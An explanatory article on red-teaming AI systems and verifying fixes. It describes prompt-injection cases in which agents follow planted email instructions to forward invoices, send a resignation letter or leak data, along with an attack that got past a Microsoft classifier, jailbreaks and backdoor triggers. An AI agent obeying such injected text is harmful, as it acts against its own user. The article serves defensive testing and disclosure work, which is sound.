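# Testing AI Systems for Vulnerabilities and Verifying That Fixes Hold

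## Vulnerabilities, exploits and fixes in AI systems

Vulnerability testing of an AI system means attacking it, with permission, to find its weaknesses, fixing them, and attacking again to check whether the fixes hold. The people or programs that carry out the attacks are called a red team. The practice and most of its vocabulary come from computer security. Most of the systems tested today are built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers connect these models to mailboxes, web browsers and other tools, and a model that uses such tools to act on a user's behalf is called an agent.

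Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox, summarise new messages on request and send messages in the user's name. A stranger sends the user a message containing an instruction, hidden from the user, to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest and forwards the invoices.

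eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration with the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that lets someone make it do what its developer or user did not intend. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, similarly defines the term as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether stated or unstated. CERT/CC includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, along with plain defects. The email assistant can therefore be vulnerable even if all its code works as the programmers intended.

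An exploit is one input or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. In this example, it is the stranger's message. The vulnerability would exist even if the stranger had never written, and other messages could use it. Some exploits do no harm and only demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, as CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* notes. A recorded exploit that does this is a proof of concept. For the assistant, it would consist of the message and the trace, which is the full record of the run: the input, the output, the tools the assistant called and what they returned.

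A fix is any change meant to remove a vulnerability or reduce its effect, and a fix that only reduces the effect is a mitigation. A retest is a test run after the fix to see whether the vulnerability remains. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which concerns language models that write software repairs, describes the standard retest for ordinary software, in which the system runs the proof again on the patched program and confirms that the crash or exploit no longer occurs.

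Two things can still go wrong after a fix. A regression is the return of a fixed vulnerability after a later change to the system, as when the assistant's developer moves to a newer model and the old message works again. A variant is a different exploit of the same underlying weakness, such as a reworded message, or the same weakness elsewhere in the system, such as when the assistant follows the same instruction in a calendar invitation.

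A patch can stop a proof of concept without fixing the underlying flaw, and a later change can undo a fix that worked. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, reviewed 18 flaws in ordinary software that were found in the first half of 2022 because attackers were already exploiting them. At least nine, including regressions, were variants of flaws that vendors had patched before. In one Windows case and one case in the Chromium browser, the vendor had blocked the path used by the proof of concept but had not fixed the root cause, so attackers reached the original flaw by another path. An Apple patch checked that a size stayed below a maximum but set no minimum. A flaw in the browser engine WebKit was fixed in 2013, reintroduced in 2016 and being exploited by 2022. Because the review covers only flaws that attackers exploited, it cannot be used to estimate what share of all patches fail.

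### Where a vulnerability can lie

The weakness in the email assistant could be in the model's learned behaviour, in the product around the model, or in the ordinary software underneath. An incident often involves more than one of these, but the kind of repair that is possible depends on where the weakness is.

Learned behaviour is what the model does because of its training. Its best-known weakness is the jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. With prompt injection the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material that the system reads, in order to turn it from the user's task, and when an agent acts on them the result is agent hijacking. (Usage varies: NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this *indirect* prompt injection and keeps *direct*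 prompt injection for instructions that come from the user.)

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that the hidden instruction works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text, and it predicts what comes next. In SQL injection, an older problem, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of this kind. OpenAI, in the statement that eWeek quotes, also thinks it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

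The product around the model consists of its permissions, its tools and the routes by which data flows in and out. A summariser that cannot send mail may be just as vulnerable to a stranger's instructions, but it cannot forward an invoice. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. According to Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, it let an outsider with no account extract data with a single crafted email, and the attack had to get past several safeguards in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions.

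AI products run on model servers, file-handling libraries and the other infrastructure that any online service needs. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report a vulnerability from their work at Microsoft that did not involve the AI model. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library, and a malicious video file could make the service access internal resources.

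Attackers ignore these divisions and attack the weakest point, whichever layer it is in, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Ordinary software has shared catalogues of flaws and scales of severity, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for categorising the weaknesses of AI.

### What each kind of fix changes

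In retraining, the developer trains the model further on examples of the attack paired with the right response, which changes the numerical parameters that produce all its outputs. OpenAI did this for Atlas, training an update directly against attacks like the one with the resignation letter. The developer hopes the model will learn something general, such as disregarding orders that arrive by email, but it may learn something much narrower. *Patcher* (2026) deals with backdoored models, in which someone has planted a secret trigger during training that switches off refusals. It warns that further training on one reported case typically suppresses the symptom but leaves the trigger working in other contexts. A planted trigger is a special kind of weakness, but it is just as difficult to tell whether any other retrained model has learned a narrow lesson or a general one.

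Adding instructions changes the text the model receives without changing its parameters. The email assistant's developer might extend the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, to warn that emails are material to summarise, never orders to follow. Or the developer might mark where each email begins and ends. David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made injection harder. But marking can't force the model to ignore the stranger's instructions, so the model may still follow them.

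A filter runs outside the model and blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. The crudest filters look for known phrases, and David C advises being wary of them because an attacker can rephrase in infinitely many ways. A trained classifier can recognise rewordings, but it has its own learned behaviour that an attacker can probe, as EchoLeak demonstrated.

Narrower permissions limit the harm when a model goes wrong. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do so while it reads a stranger's message. NIST similarly advises treating models as untrusted components. Whether this is a fix or only a mitigation depends on where one places the vulnerability. It is a fix if the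 vulnerability was the unrestricted power to send mail, but not if it was the model's tendency to act on a stranger's text, which remains and will matter again as soon as someone gives the assistant a new tool. The restriction also reduces what the assistant can do for the user.

A code patch changes the text of a program. In the FFmpeg case, the service's engineers removed the flaw by installing a secure version. They also moved the component into an isolated environment without network access, which would limit the damage from a similar flaw.

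Most developers combine several of these. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that measures such as input cleaning and better training can reduce the risk of injection but not eliminate it. They expect prompt injections to end up like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, still around but largely contained by layers of defence. David C is less optimistic and fears a wave of breaches first, but he also doesn't expect a single fix to solve the problem.

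### Why verification is harder than for ordinary software

A tester learns less from rerunning a proof of concept on a model than on a conventional program, partly because a model's outputs vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) observes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that an agent may produce different results when given exactly the same task twice. If an attack worked only occasionally before the fix, one failed attempt afterwards could be luck.

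Another is that a learned weakness has no line of code to correct. The FFmpeg engineers knew which component was faulty and could replace it. When a model forwards an invoice, the cause is spread across its parameters, which researchers can still interpret only in part. Sinha and colleagues write that small code changes fix most conventional flaws, while many well-known AI flaws have no known fix. They cite adversarial examples, images altered slightly to mislead a classifier, on which a decade of research had made little progress. A tester therefore cannot inspect a repair to confirm that it covers the root cause, and can only try inputs and observe the results.

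But the possible inputs are endless. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on image classifiers used to restrict the attacker, for instance to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. This gave defences a definite target. For language models, researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, and no one can formally quantify the security of any defence the paper surveys.

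Finally, the system may change between tests. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and Rando and colleagues complain that companies update them silently, so testers cannot be sure which version they are testing. System prompts, filters and tool settings can also change without notice. The stranger's message might stop working because of an unrelated update made in the same week as the fix, and a later update might make it work again.

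Flaws in conventional computer systems can also be hard to fix. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers regard as unpatchable in general. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents repaired conventional programs. After the original exploit had stopped working, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. This is not a failure rate for finished patches, because some intervals fell partway through a repair and the intervals are not independent of one another. Still, retesting with only the original exploit was too weak a check for these programs too. When the weakness is one an AI system has learned, the tester also has no source code to inspect.

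### Attack success rates, static attacks and adaptive attacks

A single run proves little, so testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack achieves its goal. Sending one message a hundred times gives a share of attempts, while trying a hundred different situations once each gives a share of scenarios. Both measures need a scorer, which may be a person, a rule or another model, to determine what counts as success. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, in which each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious one planted in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks, but this average hides wide differences in both the success rates and the stakes, which ranged from a harmless email to the theft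 of a user's files. The average also rises when the attacker can try again.

How the attacks were developed matters at least as much. A static attack comes from a fixed set made without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to that defence. Static sets take little effort to use and allow comparison between systems, but a developer may have trained against those attacks or similar ones. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and the strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of user tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. We can infer little about current models from these rates because the model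 is old, but the gap is a reason to be wary of any low rate based on static attacks alone. A low rate under adaptive attack is better evidence, though its strength depends on the attackers' skill and patience. Rando and colleagues noted in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

### Blocking an exploit and removing a vulnerability

Suppose the developer of the email assistant installs a fix, sends the stranger's message again, and no invoice leaves the mailbox. The model may have stopped treating email as instructions, which would fix the vulnerability. But it may only have learned to ignore that one wording, or a filter may have matched a phrase that the next attacker will not use. Either of those would only patch the exploit. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, an account of a 2023 attack that drew memorised text out of the chatbot, says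 that patching an exploit is often much easier than fixing the vulnerability.

When a class of weakness such as prompt injection has no general cure, Sinha and colleagues would have testers record the class separately from each product's particular form of it, which they would treat as a distinct vulnerability. A developer could then truthfully close the case of the forwarded invoices while the class stays open. But a failed exploit in the retest does not show whether the weakness is gone or only that one input has stopped working, because the two look the same from the outside.

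## The stages of a test-and-fix cycle in published guidance

For a retest to be informative, the tester has to know which attack worked, against which version of the system and how often, and someone has to have decided that the result was bad enough to repair. Several organisations have published processes for testing and fixing AI systems. Together, they cover nine stages: setting the scope and threat model (an account of who might attack, with what aim and what means), finding a weakness, exploiting it, recording the result, judging its severity, fixing it, retesting, reporting, and keeping the case for later versions.

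Published guidance does not show that following its recommendations makes fixes hold. Testing this would require comparing fixes made by teams that followed the recommendations with fixes made by teams that did not.

### The published processes

The fullest lists of stages come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) describes eleven activities, from scoping to a second report after the retest, but it is a primer and mostly lists techniques without working through them. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists eight steps, ending with a retest, and adds detailed procedures for particular kinds of attack. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) provides repeatable test cases for a system's application, model, infrastructure and data.

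Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on the work of a Microsoft red team, set up in 2018, that had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. They offer eight lessons and a scheme for describing attacks, but no numbered procedure.

Two other sources are mainly about where AI red teaming belongs. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming is one part of testing and evaluating AI, which is itself part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. They dispute three supposed differences between AI and other software. Other software can also kill people, and flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Other software also has to cope with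 unexpected conditions, as automatic brakes must on a slick road. It can also be unpredictable. The Therac-25 flaw was a race condition, an error that appears when operations happen to run in the wrong order, and such errors are often hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code.

This is a good reason to reuse the procedures that software engineers already have for planning and documenting tests, but it helps less with the retest. A developer who retrains a model cannot explain why a flaw is gone, as an engineer who fixes a race condition can. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do. But engineers can still prove properties of a particular program, and they sometimes do so for small, critical ones.

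Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, propose treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They cite an earlier literature review to show what each field lacks. None of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a stage for preparing with the client, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities, and none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams reported attacking an AI component. These counts cover only what researchers reported, so a team may well have prepared carefully without mentioning it.

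Opponents of this view think AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate rules for rewarding people who find them, and they worry that a structure borrowed from other software will hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that components that are secure on their own can be insecure together, so someone has to attack the whole system. That seems right for finding vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle how to verify a fix.

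The newest of these sources, *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), presents an open-source framework that runs every automated test in four phases: initialise, execute, evaluate and report. The report can suggest repairs, but the four phases don't include making them.

In the table, "required" means that a process lists the retest as one of its steps. All of these documents are voluntary.

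| Source | Stages it names | Retest after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | All nine | Required |
| OWASP AI Exchange | All nine, with reporting folded into other steps | Required |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Scope, find, exploit, record, judge severity (as impact), fix | Advised, as repeated rounds of attack and repair |
| Sinha and colleagues | Scope, find, exploit, record, judge severity, fix, report | Absent |
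| Spring and Bawa | No sequence of stages | Absent |
| Lempinen and colleagues | Find, exploit, record, report | Absent |

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues break each finding into parts. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the red team imitates. The actor's methods are described at three levels of detail. A *tactic* is a broad stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance, a *technique* is a method, such as a jailbreak, and a *procedure* is the exact series of steps needed to reproduce the result. The *weakness* is the vulnerability that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows. A *mitigation* addresses the weakness. One attack may exploit several weaknesses and do several kinds of harm, and one weakness may need more than one mitigation.

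The actor need not be hostile. In one of the team's case studies, the actor is a chatbot user in distress, and in another, an ordinary person asking an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss.

The scheme has separate entries for the technique and the weakness. This is its most useful feature for a later retest, because it reminds a team that has blocked the technique to check the weakness too.

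The paper illustrates the scheme with an imaginary assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, who sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is the model's difficulty in separating instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware if the user clicks it. Because the example is imaginary, it has no results, and it does not cover anything after the impact.

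### Setting the scope

The system's owner and the red team scope the test together, starting from a description of the system and what the owner most fears losing. OWASP recommends also involving legal and risk staff, to agree in advance on which thresholds count as failure and who must be told about a serious finding. For the scope, OWASP refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile. According to OWASP's summary, the profile recommends that teams consider the phase of the system's life, the source of the risk, and whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem.

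The result should be a written agreement, which cyber red teams call the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues say the host organisation should define the scope and the outcomes it wants, and give reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The red team should advise on the rules from its experience and then follow them. Testing can begin once both sides have agreed and the owner has authorised it.

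Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from possible impacts and working backwards to the attacks that could cause them, because a team that starts from attack methods may produce findings that have little to do with real harm. They also fit the tests to what the model can do. For example, a small model that cannot read a certain encoding will not obey instructions written in it, so testing that attack would waste effort. With the email assistant, the team would start from the stolen data and work backwards to the scammer's message. The published example identifies the system and the actor but doesn't specify the assistant's permissions or what result would count as a failure.

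### Finding and exploiting a weakness

The red team then works from the threat model, with a collection of known attacks and access to the system, and tries to produce a working exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first. Elaborate attacks that compute how to alter an input usually need full access to the model, and real attackers seldom use them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish this search from benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of questions on many models. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they only measure kinds of harm that someone has already defined.

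Automation widens the search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's team built a tool called PyRIT that generates attacks, runs them and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to decide which risks matter, and on specialists to assess answers in fields such as medicine, where a model's scoring is unreliable.

A weakness in the model alone may not be exploitable in the finished product, which may also have weaknesses that don't appear when the model is tested alone. OWASP therefore has testers check whether they can reproduce a model vulnerability in the actual system. OWASP AI Exchange gives more specific instructions. Testers should send attacks by the route that real inputs take, so that the test includes the product's filters, and should use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. Before attacking, they should confirm that each safeguard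 works under normal conditions, so that they can distinguish a safeguard that fails under attack from one that never worked. They should also send forbidden tool requests directly to the software that checks permissions, bypassing the model, because injection can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt.

For systems that look up documents before answering, the Exchange separates whether a planted document reaches the model from whether the model then follows its instructions. The same distinction would suit the email assistant. If the malicious link never appears in the summary, the model may have resisted the instruction, or a spam filter may have removed the message before it reached the model. The tester learns something about the model only in the first case.

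A search that finds no vulnerability is informative only if testers have a rule for when to stop. The OWASP AI Exchange's procedure for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to mislead a model, has testers continue for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. Its worked example is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester cannot cause a harmful error by querying the model directly. Because the threat model includes an expert with several days to spare, the tester then trains a substitute model on a database of horse pictures, develops altered images against the substitute, and finds one that causes an unacceptable error in the real system.

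One successful attempt is enough to move on to the next stage, though OWASP suggests repeating it to check whether the result is consistent. The published email example includes a technique and a weakness for this stage but does not include a trial.

### Recording the result and judging its severity

The red team writes down what it did while the system is still in the same state. OWASP AI Exchange asks for the steps to reproduce a finding and the rate at which it recurred, not just a single pass or fail. Lempinen and colleagues automate much of this with software that saves the configuration, the conversations and each of the scorer's verdicts. In their demonstration, the scorer is a small language model that also gives a brief reason for each verdict. People can then check the verdicts, which is necessary because the scorer agreed with human reviewers on 92% of cases in one version of the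 test and 79% in another. In Microsoft's scheme, the procedure serves as the record, but for the email assistant Bullwinkel and colleagues give only an outline of the attack, with no message, configuration or count of attempts.

The record then goes to whoever can accept a risk on the organisation's behalf, usually the system's owner or its risk managers, who decide whether to repair the weakness or live with it. Sinha and colleagues say the red team should contribute to this decision by demonstrating the vulnerability and arguing fairly for how serious it is.

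Under the OWASP AI Exchange's rule, a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to try the attack. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack, and should not dismiss a high-impact outcome merely because it was rare in the test. An organisation may still accept a successful attack if it sets off an alarm and staff can respond in time. The severity of the harm depends on the setting. If a customer talks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting an absurd price, the dealer is merely embarrassed unless the quotation is legally binding.

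Bullwinkel and colleagues find such judgements harder for offensive or dangerous content than for ordinary security flaws. When a prompt produces harmful output, the team may not know why it worked or how often it or similar prompts would work again. People may also disagree about whether the output was harmful. To test the image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people shown by hand.

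The email assistant is an easier case. Anyone can send the user a message, so the attack is likely, and a link that installs malware is clearly serious. Bullwinkel and colleagues name these possible harms but do not rate them.

### Fixing, and the division between finder and fixer

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams, which have the resources, develop the mitigations. OWASP describes a similar division, in which repairs typically fall to a "blue" team, which defends, or a "purple" team, which combines attack and defence. Sinha and colleagues describe closer collaboration in cyber red teaming, where the host is responsible for working with the red team to develop and implement the repair.

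Separating the job of finding vulnerabilities from the job of fixing them has several advantages. A red team that does not have to repair what it finds has no reason to go easy on the system, and it can move on to the next product, which matters when there are a hundred to test. The product team knows how its system works and will have to answer to users if a repair makes it worse. When the red team returns for the retest, the product team does not have to judge its own repairs.

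Knowledge gets lost when the red team hands a finding to the product team. The red team has usually tried many attacks and knows roughly which failures came close. If the product team receives only the attack that worked, it may fix only that. There may also be nobody responsible for the retest, because the red team has left and the product team has a deadline and good reason to consider the matter closed. Working on the repair together reduces the loss of knowledge, but a red team that helped design a fix may be less eager to break it. It is probably better for the red team to explain the weakness in full, leave the repair to the product team, and remain responsible for the retest. This is compatible with OWASP's list of activities, in which the finding goes to risk managers for repair and the evaluation resumes afterwards with a retest.

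A repair should start from the cause, which OWASP wants testers to locate in the model or in the system around it. Sometimes the cause lies in both. If a model reveals personal data, its developer can retrain it while other engineers strengthen the software that detects such data in its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and tell designers to assume that a model that receives untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information it was given. On that assumption, no repair to the email assistant's model would be enough by itself. They recommend partial measures elsewhere, such as input cleaning, but do not apply them to this example. The fix is ready for retesting once the changed system runs in the configuration that users will get.

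### Retesting

The tester needs the original exploit, a record of its success rate and the repaired system. The retest should end with a new success rate and a decision to close the case or send it back. The strictest rule is in the OWASP AI Exchange, which says that when a system fails an evasion test, its developers must add mitigations and testers must repeat the test until the system passes.

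This rule could mislead a team that applied it to prompt injection. If an exploit works on 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time even when the fix has done nothing. After three useless fixes, each retested with ten attempts, the chance that at least one retest has passed is about 72%, so a team that repeats the cycle until a retest passes may accept a fix that doesn't work. The Exchange's prompt injection procedure calls for multiple runs but doesn't set a number. The software of Lempinen and colleagues warns the user when a test category has had fewer than 100 runs, and their own demonstration, with 25, triggered the warning.

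The same Exchange procedure includes two other checks that belong in a retest. Testers vary the attack, for example with synonyms or different formatting, to see whether a filter catches more than one wording. They also try harmless inputs, because an email assistant that refused to summarise anything containing a link would withstand every attack like the scammer's but be of little use to its owner.

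Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "break-fix cycles", in which a red team attacks a system and developers mitigate the problems it finds, repeating both steps until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this approach with its Phi-3 language models. Microsoft's summary of the paper adds a measurement step between attack and mitigation. New attacks in each round are useful because a mitigation can introduce risks that rerunning the old exploit would miss. The cycles aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

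The paper's examples do not show such a cycle. Of the five case studies and the email example, only the case study about the outdated video library reports a fix, and none reports a retest.

### Reporting and keeping the case

In OWASP's process, the red team writes a report and then holds a debriefing, where the system's staff can point out mistakes. The team corrects the report if necessary before risk managers decide what to do. After the retest, it writes a second report and holds another debriefing. OWASP AI Exchange adds that testers should list the kinds of threat they did not test and treat those gaps as findings. Otherwise, a reader may assume that a threat missing from the report was tested and no problem was found. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the lack of a standard way to communicate findings as an open problem and offer their scheme as a step towards such a standard.

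Some reports must also go outside the organisation. Sinha and colleagues want the host and the red team to agree at the start on who will notify other affected parties, and on a grace period after which the red team may publish. They cite a case where this might have helped, in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. Sinha and colleagues expect disclosure to take longer and involve more parties when an AI flaw has no known fix.

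The last stage is ongoing. The team that maintains the system takes over the proof of concept, its scoring rule and the earlier results, and reruns the test when something changes. OWASP AI Exchange says to rerun tests regularly, and at least before deployment, and to review the attacks as methods improve. OWASP has testers use the successes and failures of past attacks to design new ones. Rerunning old attacks and developing new ones are both necessary, because a saved exploit is a static attack, which can reveal a regression but not a variant that nobody has thought of.

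The Exchange also advises teams to keep the attacks whose risk they decided to accept, in case the context changes. If the email assistant could only write summaries, its owner might reasonably accept the risk that a scammer could slip a false sentence into one. The owner would need to reconsider that decision if the assistant gained the ability to send mail.

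## What a report must record so that others can reproduce the finding

A retest may take place months after the original finding, and the person who runs it may never have met the person who found the vulnerability. If the written record is incomplete, the retester can't tell whether a different result comes from the fix or from some other difference between the two tests.

### The evidence record

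Reporting forms vary widely in what they collect. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms from AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. The shortest, from OpenAI, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the US research organisation MITRE, had 53. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and in what location. How the reporter reached it matters because the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Yet most of the forms had a specific field only for the model's name.

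*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) gives a fuller list for tests of agents. Shaw audited a prompt injection benchmark whose creators had saved only overall percentages. Without records of individual runs, nobody could reproduce the published figures or notice from the reports that the test had errors. Shaw's replacement saves a manifest for each run that identifies the model, the defence, the time and the exact versions of the test set and software. It also saves a trace for each scenario, with the emails and files in the agent's environment, every tool call and its result, any call that a defence blocked, the final output and the rule for success. A reader who doubts a score can apply a different success rule to the same traces, usually without running the agent again.

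These lists, combined with the OWASP AI Exchange's advice on test conditions and success rates, give nine items.

| Item | Why a retest needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs, including any planted email or file | A small change of wording can make an attack fail |
| Model, version and route of access | The tester may otherwise compare two different models |
| System instructions and filters | A change in these can look like a change in the model |
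| Tools and permissions | An agent that didn't send an invoice may have had no means to send it |
| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words | A less random setting can make an occasional failure disappear |
| Full trace | The tester can see how far the attack got and check the score |
| Number of attempts and successes | One success could mean a rate of 100% or of 1% |
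| Scoring rule | A stricter definition of success lowers the rate by itself |
| Date | The developer can look up what was running and what has changed since |

Longpre and colleagues compared forms using a set of categories, none of which was specifically for system instructions or sampling settings. Outsiders often cannot see these, but they can supply the time and a session identifier, which the developer can use to find the rest in its own logs. A complete record may therefore need contributions from both, and the outsider cannot check the developer's part.

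At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. While handling the reports, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues discovered that the filter was set more permissively than they expected (*To Err is AI*, 2024). When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse instead of inserting a fixed refusal, and OLMo could disobey those instructions. This made jailbreaks easier, but participants could not see the setting and so could not record it in their reports.

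Suppose a participant reported a jailbreak that worked on 8 of 20 attempts but named only the two models. Months later, an engineer retrains OLMo, rebuilds the system with the filter set to return a fixed refusal, and sees the same prompt fail 20 times. The engineer might credit the retraining, but the filter setting could have produced this result even if OLMo had not improved. Anyone using the new OLMo with the old filter setting could still be exposed. If the report had included the setting, the engineer could have kept it the same and tested the retraining alone.

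### Coordinated flaw disclosure

A complete record of a bad output does not establish that the output reveals anything new, because machine-learning models make mistakes even when they work as well as their developers promised. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore argue that an issue with a model has to be statistically valid. They propose a reporting process adapted from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer-security practice of telling the vendor before the public.

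They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This is broader than a vulnerability because it includes bias and other failures that need no attacker. To make the definition usable, the vendor must publish a model card, a document that describes what the whole system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the vendor will not fix soon. In one example, a malware detector's vendor states that it misses 10% of malicious programs. A list of ten missed programs would not contradict this, because a test of a hundred programs should produce about that many, but a way of disguising programs that got ninety out of a hundred past the detector would.

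The reporter submits a set of inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. A single input is acceptable at this stage. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its intent. If the data are incomplete or biased, the vendor can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's own data in confidence. Once the vendor accepts a report, the examples stay on file for periodic retests, which can reveal a regression.

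Requiring statistical validity protects a vendor from someone who tries a thousand prompts and publishes the three worst answers. The requirement suits claims about bias or accuracy better than claims about attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. A scammer with one message that hijacks an email assistant will send it to everyone, so the relevant sample is repeated runs of that message. The assistant's failure rate on ordinary mail hardly matters. Cattell and colleagues partly allow for this. They see little use in a report of one missed spam email but value a report of an easy way around the spam filter, and they accept that some outputs are intolerable even once. They leave the line between these cases to individual judgement and do not set a number of trials.

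The vendor writes the card and could put an embarrassing weakness out of scope. One of the paper's own sample statements excludes prompt injection for a model released without protections. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests a clause that would bring any sufficiently common use of a general-purpose model into scope, even if the vendor had not planned for it.

### The DEF CON exercise

The event with OLMo and WildGuard tested this proposal. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The organisers had deliberately put claims in the model card that no model could meet, so participants had plenty to disprove. The software logged every prompt and output, so participants could not run a prompt many times and report only the failures. When the judges checked some reports against the logs, they found arguments that the data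 did not support.

The judges asked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. To save time, they did the easiest checks first. They returned most reports to their authors at this stage as insignificant. The most common reason for rejection was that the report gave a proof of concept for a known kind of failure but did not demonstrate a systematic flaw.

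This standard frustrated participants who were used to proving a vulnerability with one working exploit. During the first day, the judges introduced prizes of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreak prompts by the end of the day. One security engineer objected to both the original standard and this last change, but then learned to demonstrate more general failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues conclude that vendors should aim for systematic evidence but give limited recognition to single exploits. This seems sensible, since people often first discover a systematic flaw through a single exploit.

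Another participant noticed that OLMo supported all common uses according to its card, and showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The organisers accepted the finding and changed the card to exclude legal advice. That may warn careful users, but it does not change the model, so asking the same questions again would presumably produce the same kind of advice.

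Unlike most outside reporters, the participants had organisers in the room to explain what a good report needed. The judges represented OLMo's own safety programme, so they were less independent than Cattell and colleagues wanted for disputes. The software did not let participants label each output as harmful or harmless, so they had to describe their judgements in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues regard such labelling as the most powerful improvement that organisers could make.

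### A common form for outside reports

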